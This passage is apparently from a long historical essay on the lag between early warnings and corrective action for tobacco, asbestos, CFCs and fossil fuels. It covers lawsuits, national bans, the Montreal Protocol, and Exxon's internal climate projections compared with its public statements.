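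American regulators could not have done the same. Congress had excluded tobacco from the main consumer safety laws. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes anyway in 1996, but the Supreme Court later ruled that the agency lacked the authority, which Congress granted only in 2009. Williams and Wigand could act without a majority in Congress, but they needed access to internal information and a willingness to take the consequences. That route depends on a company having human employees.

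Starting with Mississippi in 1994, state governments sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. These suits avoided the argument about personal choice because the plaintiffs were states, not smokers. They also let the states demand company files, and a case in Minnesota alone produced tens of millions of pages. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop advertising on billboards, and to close the research body that grew out of the Plaza meeting. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies.

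In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the federal government's own case that the companies had violated a racketeering law written for organized crime. In a 1,683-page opinion, she found that they had lied about the dangers for more than fifty years, suppressed research and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. She rejected one charge, that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. A higher court had already barred her from imposing the largest penalties. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they delayed until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *10 appalling tobacco facts*.

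Health warnings, taxes and rules against smoking indoors, rather than these lawsuits, caused most of the fall in smoking from 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 24% by the 1998 settlement. The settlement then raised cigarette prices, which made more people quit, but it also gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, the attorneys general of more than thirty states asked the court to reduce it because they feared the company would stop paying them.

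The documents probably had their largest effect on how governments deal with the industry. British officials had relied for years on voluntary agreements about labels and marketing. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document from a large British tobacco company shows that the industry knew these agreements didn't work and used them to prevent real regulation. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005 and now covers more than 180 countries, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

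Tobacco has no clear date of correction. Cigarettes are legal almost everywhere, and smoking declined under many partial rules, none of which ended most of the harm. The 1998 settlement is perhaps the best single date for the United States, 48 years after Doll and Hill's paper. Honest scientific doubt accounts for between six and fourteen of those years. The rest of the delay came from the companies, smokers' addiction and governments' interests, and the companies worked hard to strengthen both the addiction and those interests.

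### Thirty years in which the asbestos companies barely had to resist

In 1899, a year after Lucy Deane's report on asbestos dust, a London doctor named Montague Murray examined a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who had been working in his room when he started. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that employers now went to considerable trouble to control dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work, which officials largely ignored too.

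By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Robin Hanson could fairly cite this as evidence for his view of insurance, since the insurers acted twelve years before any government studied the workers' health. But Gee and Greenberg add that the industry's insurers later forgot the lesson, and asbestos claims helped bring Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

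The British government finally commissioned a proper study in the late 1920s. Its inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the job to 66% among those with twenty years or more. The study probably underestimated the disease, because the inspectors saw only people still well enough to work. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. They covered some factory processes but not the people who fitted or removed asbestos insulation, who often breathed more dust. The authorities prosecuted only two cases under the rules up to 1968.

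Most of the delay up to 1931 came from officials who didn't investigate. After that, the companies had definite evidence of harm and hid it. In 1935 the president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. Manufacturers paid for animal experiments on terms that let them control publication, and two American reports of extra cancers in mice stayed unpublished.

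In 1953 the British firm Turner Brothers asked Doll to study the deaths of its workers. He found that those with twenty years of exposure to asbestos had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

It's unclear how much delay this secrecy caused. German authorities accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938, when reports had already been published in English and German. Five years later they let workers claim compensation for lung cancer caused by asbestos. So a government could recognize the link without seeing the hidden experiments. Britain didn't offer compensation for the cancer until the 1980s, and then only to workers who also had asbestosis.

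### Why current conditions always looked safe

The slow onset of the cancers also created a less obvious problem, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Suppose a factory halves its dust every ten years and cancer appears 25 years after exposure. The cancers doctors count today then come from air that was nearly six times (2^2.5) as dusty as today's. The manager can truthfully say that conditions have improved enormously since then. Nobody can tell for another 25 years whether the new conditions are safe, and by then the manager can say the same thing again.

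Factories also held parties for their pensioners. Workers pointed to the healthy old men who came as evidence that the dust was harmless, but the people who would have disproved this were dead. Deane had explained the mistake in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who seem to thrive in it, and that only reliable death statistics could settle the matter.

Irving Selikoff, a doctor in New York, had noticed that 15 of 17 patients from one asbestos factory had asbestos diseases. When the company refused him access to its files, he used the insulation workers' union's membership lists instead. Of 392 men with at least twenty years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. Some had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. It is rare in people who haven't breathed asbestos, and a few months of exposure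 can be enough to cause it. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

Even then, demand kept asbestos in use. Works in Progress' *The Asbestos Times* explains that asbestos had become popular because the fast-growing cities of the late nineteenth century burned so easily. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet called it "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos entirely, since it might save more lives than it endangered. The journal was badly wrong about the deaths, but asbestos did protect people from fire. The stronger objection to keeping it in use is that it could often be replaced. Some American refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s, and most uses of asbestos had substitutes by the 1970s. Asbestos cartels worked to slow the spread of those substitutes, so the companies were partly responsible for the lack of alternatives that their defenders cited.

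### How American courts ended most asbestos use and then overturned the ban

Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas for more than thirty years when he sued his suppliers. In 1973, after his death, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers had a duty to warn workers like him. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the case that began the modern era of asbestos lawsuits. Lawyers in later cases found the letters of 1935, which made it very hard for manufacturers to deny they had known. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while it was still profitable. By 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed claims, and companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion, according to the RAND Corporation. More than half of that went to lawyers and other costs.

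A former Johns-Manville director later argued that honest research, insistent warnings and less dust would have saved lives and probably the company too. If he was right, the silence of 1935 didn't serve even the shareholders in the end, which fits Danny Hillis's picture of a corporation better than Russell's. But the managers who chose silence had collected nearly fifty years of profits before the bankruptcy, which others had to deal with.

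Asbestos use in the United States fell 96%, from about 800,000 metric tons in 1973 to about 35,000 in 1991, although there was no general ban for nearly all of that time. Workplace limits and public fear contributed, but the lawsuits made the cost of asbestos clear to anyone thinking of selling it. They did roughly what Arthur Pigou's tax was meant to do, though decades late and very wastefully.

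The Environmental Protection Agency issued a ban in 1989, after ten years of work. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two neighboring states, struck most of it down. The judges didn't dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but they held that the agency had failed to show that nothing less burdensome would do, as the law then required. They also mocked the expense. The bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about a quarter of a billion dollars, they wrote, and over 13 years would save fewer than half as many people as toothpicks would kill. Their arithmetic wasn't absurd, because the ban would have saved relatively few lives, partly because most asbestos use had already ended.

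Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of white asbestos, mainly in chlorine production, gaskets and brakes. The government considered reopening the rule in 2025 but decided against it that July. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them. The challengers included chemical industry associations that thought the ban went too far, and a union, firefighters and health groups that thought it didn't go far enough.

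The rule therefore remains in force, but no court has ruled that it is sound. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The asbestos rule also doesn't cover the asbestos already in older buildings, which is now a main source of exposure for firefighters and demolition workers.

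### The same science, different dates

After 1964, every rich country had access to the same evidence about asbestos. If slow science explained the delay, their bans should have come at about the same time.

| Country | General ban took effect | Asbestos industry |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1983 | No mines or large manufacturers |
| Sweden | 1986 | Main asbestos-cement factory closed in 1977 |
| Germany | 1993 | Large manufacturers, already switching to other fibers |
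| France | 1997 | Large manufacturers, represented on a semi-official committee |
| Britain | 1999 | Large manufacturers |
| Canada | 2018 | Among the world's largest exporters; last mines closed in 2011 |
| United States | 2024 (remaining uses of white asbestos) | Last mine closed in 2002 |
| Russia | None | World's largest producer |

The pattern of national asbestos bans fits economic interest fairly well. Canada challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. It kept mining for another decade and banned asbestos seven years after its last mines closed. In France, industry representatives sat with officials, unions and scientists on a committee that recommended "controlled use" from 1982 until it dissolved in 1995. The government announced a ban within about a year of the committee's end. Germany is a partial exception because its manufacturers were also large, but they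 had less to lose once they could sell a substitute.

Some unions also defended the asbestos industry because asbestos towns needed the jobs, while unions in other countries led the campaign against it. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then executive director of the European Environment Agency, wrote in the preface to its case studies that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. Some dates in the table are misleading. They make the United States look like the slowest rich country, even though its use of asbestos had collapsed decades before its ban.

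The quick countries give a rough idea of how long the correction had to take. Iceland and Sweden needed about twenty years after 1964, including time spent waiting for good substitutes. Britain took about fourteen years longer, and Canada more than thirty years longer. Business interests probably explain much of that extra time. Their share of the total delay could be larger than this comparison suggests, because the cartels also made substitutes scarcer for the quick countries.

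The hundred years between Deane's warning and Britain's decision to ban asbestos fall into three almost equal periods. For the first 32 years, up to the 1930 study, officials mostly neglected the problem. For the next 34, manufacturers hid evidence, but the cancers' long latency and the demands of the Second World War also caused delay. During the last 34, experts agreed and substitutes became available, so industry resistance best explains much of the delay. A fair guess is that the companies caused at least fifteen of the hundred years and perhaps fifty.

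A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the country 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 that the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030. A ban in 1965 would have been difficult because there were fewer substitutes. Still, the estimate shows that a delay during the years of heaviest use can do far more damage than an equally long one at the start, when few people worked with asbestos.

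### How much harm remains

The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year. Gannon, Bach and colleagues put the figure above 8 million in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (2023). About one adult in ten still smokes in Britain and the United States. Worldwide, the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to about 1.2 billion in 2024, even though the population grew. The share of adults who use tobacco fell from about a third to a fifth over the same period.

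Roughly four in five tobacco users live in low- and middle-income countries, so most of the deaths will occur there. But rates of use have fallen in most of the world, fastest in South and Southeast Asia, and Europe now has the highest rate of any WHO region.

Deaths also lag far behind smoking. In the United States, annual lung cancer deaths peaked in 2005, at 163,500, according to *Beyond Unconscious Bias to the Manufacture of Doubt*. That was 41 years after the Surgeon General's report.

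Asbestos did move to other countries, though world production has fallen from a peak of nearly 5 million metric tons a year in the 1970s to a little over 1 million. Most of it now comes from Russia, Kazakhstan and China. India is the largest importer and uses it mainly in cement roofing sheets. The main treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals requires exporters to get a country's informed consent before shipping a listed substance. But adding a substance requires consensus, and a few countries, led by the producers, have repeatedly blocked the listing of white asbestos since 2006.

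The World Health Organization estimates that more than 200,000 people a year still die from asbestos they breathed at work. Many of these deaths occur in countries that banned asbestos long ago.

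## CFCs: why one correction came quickly

Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded gasoline, also led the General Motors team that developed CFCs in 1928. At the time, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could kill people when they leaked. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and barely toxic. Midgley once inhaled some in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it. DuPont sold them as Freon, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and blow the bubbles in insulating foam.

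A chemist warned the US government about leaded gasoline before the first sale, but nobody seems to have suspected CFCs for more than forty years. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also turned out to make them dangerous.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 30 miles up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs released at ground level don't break down or wash out in rain, so they stay in the air for decades. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured them and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

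Air currents slowly carry the gases up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and free a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$

$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. It can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a less reactive compound.

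The loss is much worse over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine reacts with the cloud particles and destroys ozone when sunlight returns in the southern spring. This produces the ozone hole, an area of very thin ozone that opens and closes each year.

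### From a theory to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in *Nature* in 1974. They hadn't measured any loss of ozone, but they named the harm and gave grounds for expecting it, so their paper counts as the first credible warning.

Americans reacted quickly. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1977 the federal government announced a ban on most of them. Customers gave up little, since a roll-on deodorant works about as well as a spray.

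Then the correction stalled. The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration had little interest in them. The National Academy of Sciences also cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2 and 4%. By the mid-1980s, ten years after the warning, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and the problem was getting worse.

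In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still flying instruments through the ozone hole that month to find its cause, so governments acted before the experts had agreed on it.

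| Event | Date | Years after the 1974 warning |
|---|---|---|
| United States announces a ban on most CFC aerosols | 1977 | 3 |
| Scientists report the ozone hole | 1985 | 11 |
| Countries sign the Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 13 |
| DuPont decides to stop making CFCs | 1988 | 14 |
| Governments agree in London to a full phase-out and a fund for poorer countries | 1990 | 16 |
| Phase-out takes effect in rich countries | 1996 | 22 |
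| Phase-out takes effect in developing countries | 2010 | 36 |
| Expected recovery of ozone over Antarctica | About 2066 | 92 |

The London agreement of 1990 is a better end date for the correction than the usual choice, the 1987 treaty. The treaty's halving of CFC use would not have ended most of the harm, and the EPA was saying at the time that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The lag to the London agreement was 16 years, whereas Britain took 100 years to reach the same kind of decision about asbestos. The American lag of 63 years for leaded gasoline is measured to the date the strict limit took effect. Measured the same way, the lag for CFCs is 22 years.

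### What DuPont said, and why it changed sides

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company at first asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

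Some of DuPont's statements were less measured. *Du Pont*, a case study by Greenpeace, reports that the chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish" in a 1975 trade magazine. The remark is surprising because Maxwell and Briscoe describe Irving Shapiro, the chairman at the time, as unusually willing to work with regulators. In 1979 DuPont said that nobody had detected ozone depletion, which was a fair description of the evidence. The next year it helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against further rules.

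Like the tobacco industry, DuPont campaigned for delay while the science was uncertain. But the chemical companies spent $3 million to $5 million on university research into whether CFCs destroy ozone, whereas the tobacco industry's committee mostly avoided studying smoke.

In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modeled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Nearly every scenario led to significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted the result, and in September DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

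The company also had financial reasons. The collapse of aerosol sales had left American producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, hadn't risen in more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Buyers could easily afford the change. If the CFCs in a $600 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18.

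DuPont preferred a worldwide limit on CFCs to an American one. After the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, Europe kept using them, and US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts how the environmental group, which had also sued over leaded gasoline, sued the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. The settlement gave the agency a deadline, so without a treaty, American companies might again have faced restrictions that their foreign rivals escaped.

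Maxwell and Briscoe give these interests a large share of the credit, while DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. The dates suggest that both mattered. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research when the threat of regulation faded, so the prospect of profit alone wasn't enough. On March 4, 1988, its chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not require dramatic cuts. On March 15, an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont announced on March 24 that it would phase out production, though the market had hardly changed since Heckert's refusal.

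Independent scientists could measure CFCs anywhere on Earth, but almost nobody outside DuPont knew about PFOA. Replacing CFCs also promised new profits, while an incinerator for PFOA was purely a cost. DuPont probably acted faster on CFCs for these reasons, and not because its managers had become more public-spirited since their decision about PFOA in 1984.

### Which conditions mattered

The small number of CFC producers and the availability of substitutes, which people often credit for the speed, probably did make the harm easier to correct. But they can't fully explain it, because leaded gasoline had both. Ethyl dominated the market, and alcohol also stopped engine knock. Asbestos had substitutes too. It also mattered who would sell the substitute. DuPont expected to lead the market for whatever replaced CFCs, whereas Ethyl had nothing to gain from alcohol.

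In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that American support for the treaty decided the outcome, and that a comparison of domestic costs and benefits drove that support. In the late 1980s, the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost.

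International agreements often must solve a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by leaving the work to others even though all would gain if everyone acted. On these figures, acting alone was worthwhile for the United States, so it did not face this dilemma.

The figures depend on a low discount rate, which gives a lot of weight to Americans not yet born. Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who responded to Sunstein in 2008, doubted that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thought the comparison with climate change downplayed important differences. Sunstein's explanation could hold even if the estimates were wrong, as long as officials believed them. But the estimates can't explain the 1977 aerosol ban, which came a decade earlier. They also can't explain why India or China joined, because they covered only Americans.

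The discovery of the ozone hole helps explain the timing. CFC policy had stalled for about five years before scientists found the hole, and the public could picture a hole in the sky much more easily than a gradual decline in ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, even if it wasn't a scientific one. Negotiators officially disregarded the hole because nobody had proved its cause. NRDC had sued before the discovery, so some new American rule might have come anyway, but a worldwide phase-out by 1990 seems much less likely without the discovery.

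Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Treaty members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped buying products that contained them. A country that stayed out to make cheap CFCs would have lost most of its customers. The rules also reduced *leakage*, the movement of a polluting industry to places without rules. Sunstein notes that he puts less weight on enforcement and leakage than the economist Scott Barrett does. Every country eventually ratified the treaty, which is consistent with Barrett's view, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect because an effective trade penalty rarely has to be used.

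Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to help them pay for the change. China then joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, including $335 million left unspent from earlier, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

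The treaty was also easy to tighten. If members can't agree unanimously, a large majority can vote for faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. Governments used this procedure in 1990 to replace the halving of CFC use with a phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Most of the protection came from these later decisions. The negotiators might have left without a treaty if they had insisted on a complete ban in 1987.

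### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated the atmosphere of a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and similar gases, and production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere above the tropics collapsed to almost nothing around the 2050s. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled in summer at the latitudes of Europe and the United States. According to NASA's summary, a person in Washington, DC, could be sunburned in five minutes.

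CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and extra ultraviolet light damages plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. In 2021 Paul Young of Lancaster University and colleagues estimated that the two effects together would have added about 2.5°C of warming by 2100.

These numbers are a better measure of the danger of CFCs than of the Montreal Protocol's effect. Growth of 3% a year was a reasonable assumption in 1987, when DuPont expected several percent. But at that rate production would have grown about tenfold by 2065, and people would surely have reacted before then to disappearing ozone and burned skin. The realistic alternative to the protocol was a later treaty. A 2015 study by Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and colleagues gives a better idea of the harm a delay would have done. They estimated that without the protocol, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger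 by 2013, and a hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2011.

### The CFC-11 episode

Production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or roughly 25%, since 2012, most likely because someone was making it illegally.

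The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* reported that many clues in the search that followed pointed to China. Eighteen Chinese foam companies admitted to investigators from a campaign group that they used CFC-11. The strongest evidence came from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded bursts of the gas when the wind blew from certain directions. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used weather models to trace the air back to its source. In 2019 they reported that eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, was emitting about 7,000 tons a year more than before 2013, or 40 to 60% of the global increase.

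China inspected factories and shut down illegal production. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons, or 26%, to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012. The cheating largely ended within about a year after scientists exposed it, even though the treaty has no police and the source was in one of the world's most powerful countries.

Detection took longer, about five years, and depended partly on the monitoring stations happening to be downwind of the factories. Large parts of Africa, South America and Asia have no similar coverage. Nobody located the rest of the increase. In November 2026 governments discussed adding stations but couldn't agree on how to run them. They are also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions account for.

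### Recovery and the replacement gases

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. If governments keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the most recent full UN assessment, from 2022. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

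The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex was unusually strong. NOAA reports that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

Recovery could still take longer than the UN expected. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that these emissions are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to ten years, partly because of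 spacecraft debris.

The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they warm the climate strongly. By 2016, global HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year. That October, governments meeting in Kigali agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment, that world production and use peaked in 2023, and that the cuts should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

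Scientists knew that HFCs were greenhouse gases long before Kigali, and governments had listed them in the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997. So countries replaced CFCs with a product they knew would warm the climate, then took 19 years after Kyoto to agree on a plan to limit it everywhere. The switch was still an improvement, since CFCs had damaged the ozone layer and warmed the climate too. It also helped that governments could extend an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to cover HFCs.

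### How rare the conditions were

One success shows that a quick global correction is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same treaty during the Cold War, and a large industry gave up a profitable product before the worst damage occurred. It is harder to say how often this could happen again, because CFCs were in some ways unusually easy to give up. They brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales, so the company could stop making them without risking its survival. An oil company can't do the same with oil, and most of the world's energy supply emits carbon dioxide. Nobody was addicted to CFCs, and few customers cared which coolant their refrigerator used as long as it worked.

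People created other conditions on purpose. NRDC's lawsuit put a deadline on a reluctant agency, and negotiators designed the trade rules, the fund and the voting procedure. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at the same station since the 1950s, long before anyone had a practical reason to. A government preparing for an unknown hazard could copy all of this, though it couldn't arrange for the leading company to profit from the solution.

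The world was also lucky to have any time to act. Bromine destroys ozone about a hundred times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, an ozone hole could have covered the whole world in every season by the 1970s. Nobody had thought about the effect of either element on the ozone layer before 1974, so the damage would have come before the first credible warning, and even a correction lag of 16 years would have been far too long.

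## Fossil fuels: a harm known early and still only partly corrected

The danger of CFCs came as a surprise, but by the 1890s scientists understood how burning coal might warm the planet. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through and absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the world by 5 or 6°C. He welcomed the prospect of a milder climate, so his paper was not a warning.

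In November 1959, at a New York conference marking the oil industry's centennial, the physicist Edward Teller warned executives that a 10% rise in carbon dioxide would melt the ice caps and put New York under water. He was right that the ice caps would shrink but greatly overestimated how much. The carbon dioxide concentration has risen by about 35% since then, and the ice caps are still there.

A better date for the first credible warning is November 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers reported that carbon dioxide from fuel might noticeably change the climate by 2000. Within days, Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main American trade association, described the report at the group's annual meeting and said time was running out. In 1968, scientists the institute had hired told it that significant temperature changes were almost certain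 by the end of the century.

If we count from 1965, the correction lag is 61 years and growing. The dates support Stuart Russell's 2019 remark that the companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier. But the White House published the 1965 report, so the government had the same warning as the industry.

### How accurate Exxon's projections were

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's top managers on the greenhouse effect. The next year he wrote that people had perhaps five to ten years before hard decisions about energy became critical. Exxon put instruments on a supertanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, and later built climate models. In 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran part of this research, told a colleague that Exxon had an ethical responsibility to let its scientists publish, and the company let them.

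Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how good the research was in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections reported between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

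For each projection, Supran and colleagues compared the predicted warming per decade with the warming that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 were accurate, four predicted too little warming, and two predicted too much. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. If each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 were accurate, so the study reports a range of 63 to 83%.

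A projection can also fail because people burned more or less fuel than its author expected, which isn't a mistake about the climate. A second test therefore compared the warming with the extra heat that greenhouse gases had trapped, and 12 of the 16 projections passed.

Vague forecasts pass such tests easily, because a wide margin of error includes almost anything. So the study also gave each projection a skill score:

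$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the projection}}{\text{error of a forecast of no warming}}$

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. For example, if the no-warming forecast is typically off by 0.5°C and the projection by 0.15°C, the projection scores 70%. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. Eighteen models by academic and government scientists averaged 69%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, in testimony that made global warming front-page news, scored between 38% and 66%.

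ExxonMobil (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999) replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, but its argument did not rebut the accuracy figures. It cited a New York judge who had praised its employees' diligence in 2019, after a trial over whether the company had misled investors about the cost of future climate rules. The judge cleared the company of that charge, but he wrote that his decision didn't absolve it of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

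Readers have reason to check the study carefully. Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against ExxonMobil, and two of the three had given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies. But the documents are public, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Exxon has long said that its understanding of the climate developed along with everyone else's, and the study supports this. Exxon's forecasts were about as good as independent ones, and the forecast with the highest score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy. Unlike the regulators near DuPont's plant, governments would have learned little from the company's files that they couldn't learn elsewhere. The files matter because they make Exxon's later public statements much harder to excuse.

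### What the companies told the public

| Subject | What company scientists found | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people cause warming | None of the projections allowed for no human effect | 2000: science cannot yet confirm that fossil fuels have caused significant warming |
| Climate models | 1982: carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would mean 1.3°C more warming than at 450 | 2015: nobody really knows the difference, because the models "simply are not that good" |
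| A coming ice age | 1977: carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | 1997: some of today's "prophets of doom" predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| When the human effect would be detectable | 1979–1985: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainty still limits any objective measure of the human role |

The statements in the table come from Exxon's chief executives, Lee Raymond and then Rex Tillerson, or from the company itself. Some of the scientific uncertainty was real, and a cautious executive could honestly have stressed it in 1988, but it is harder to believe that the later statements were honest caution. An internal Exxon memo from 1988 also proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, which shows that doing so was a policy.

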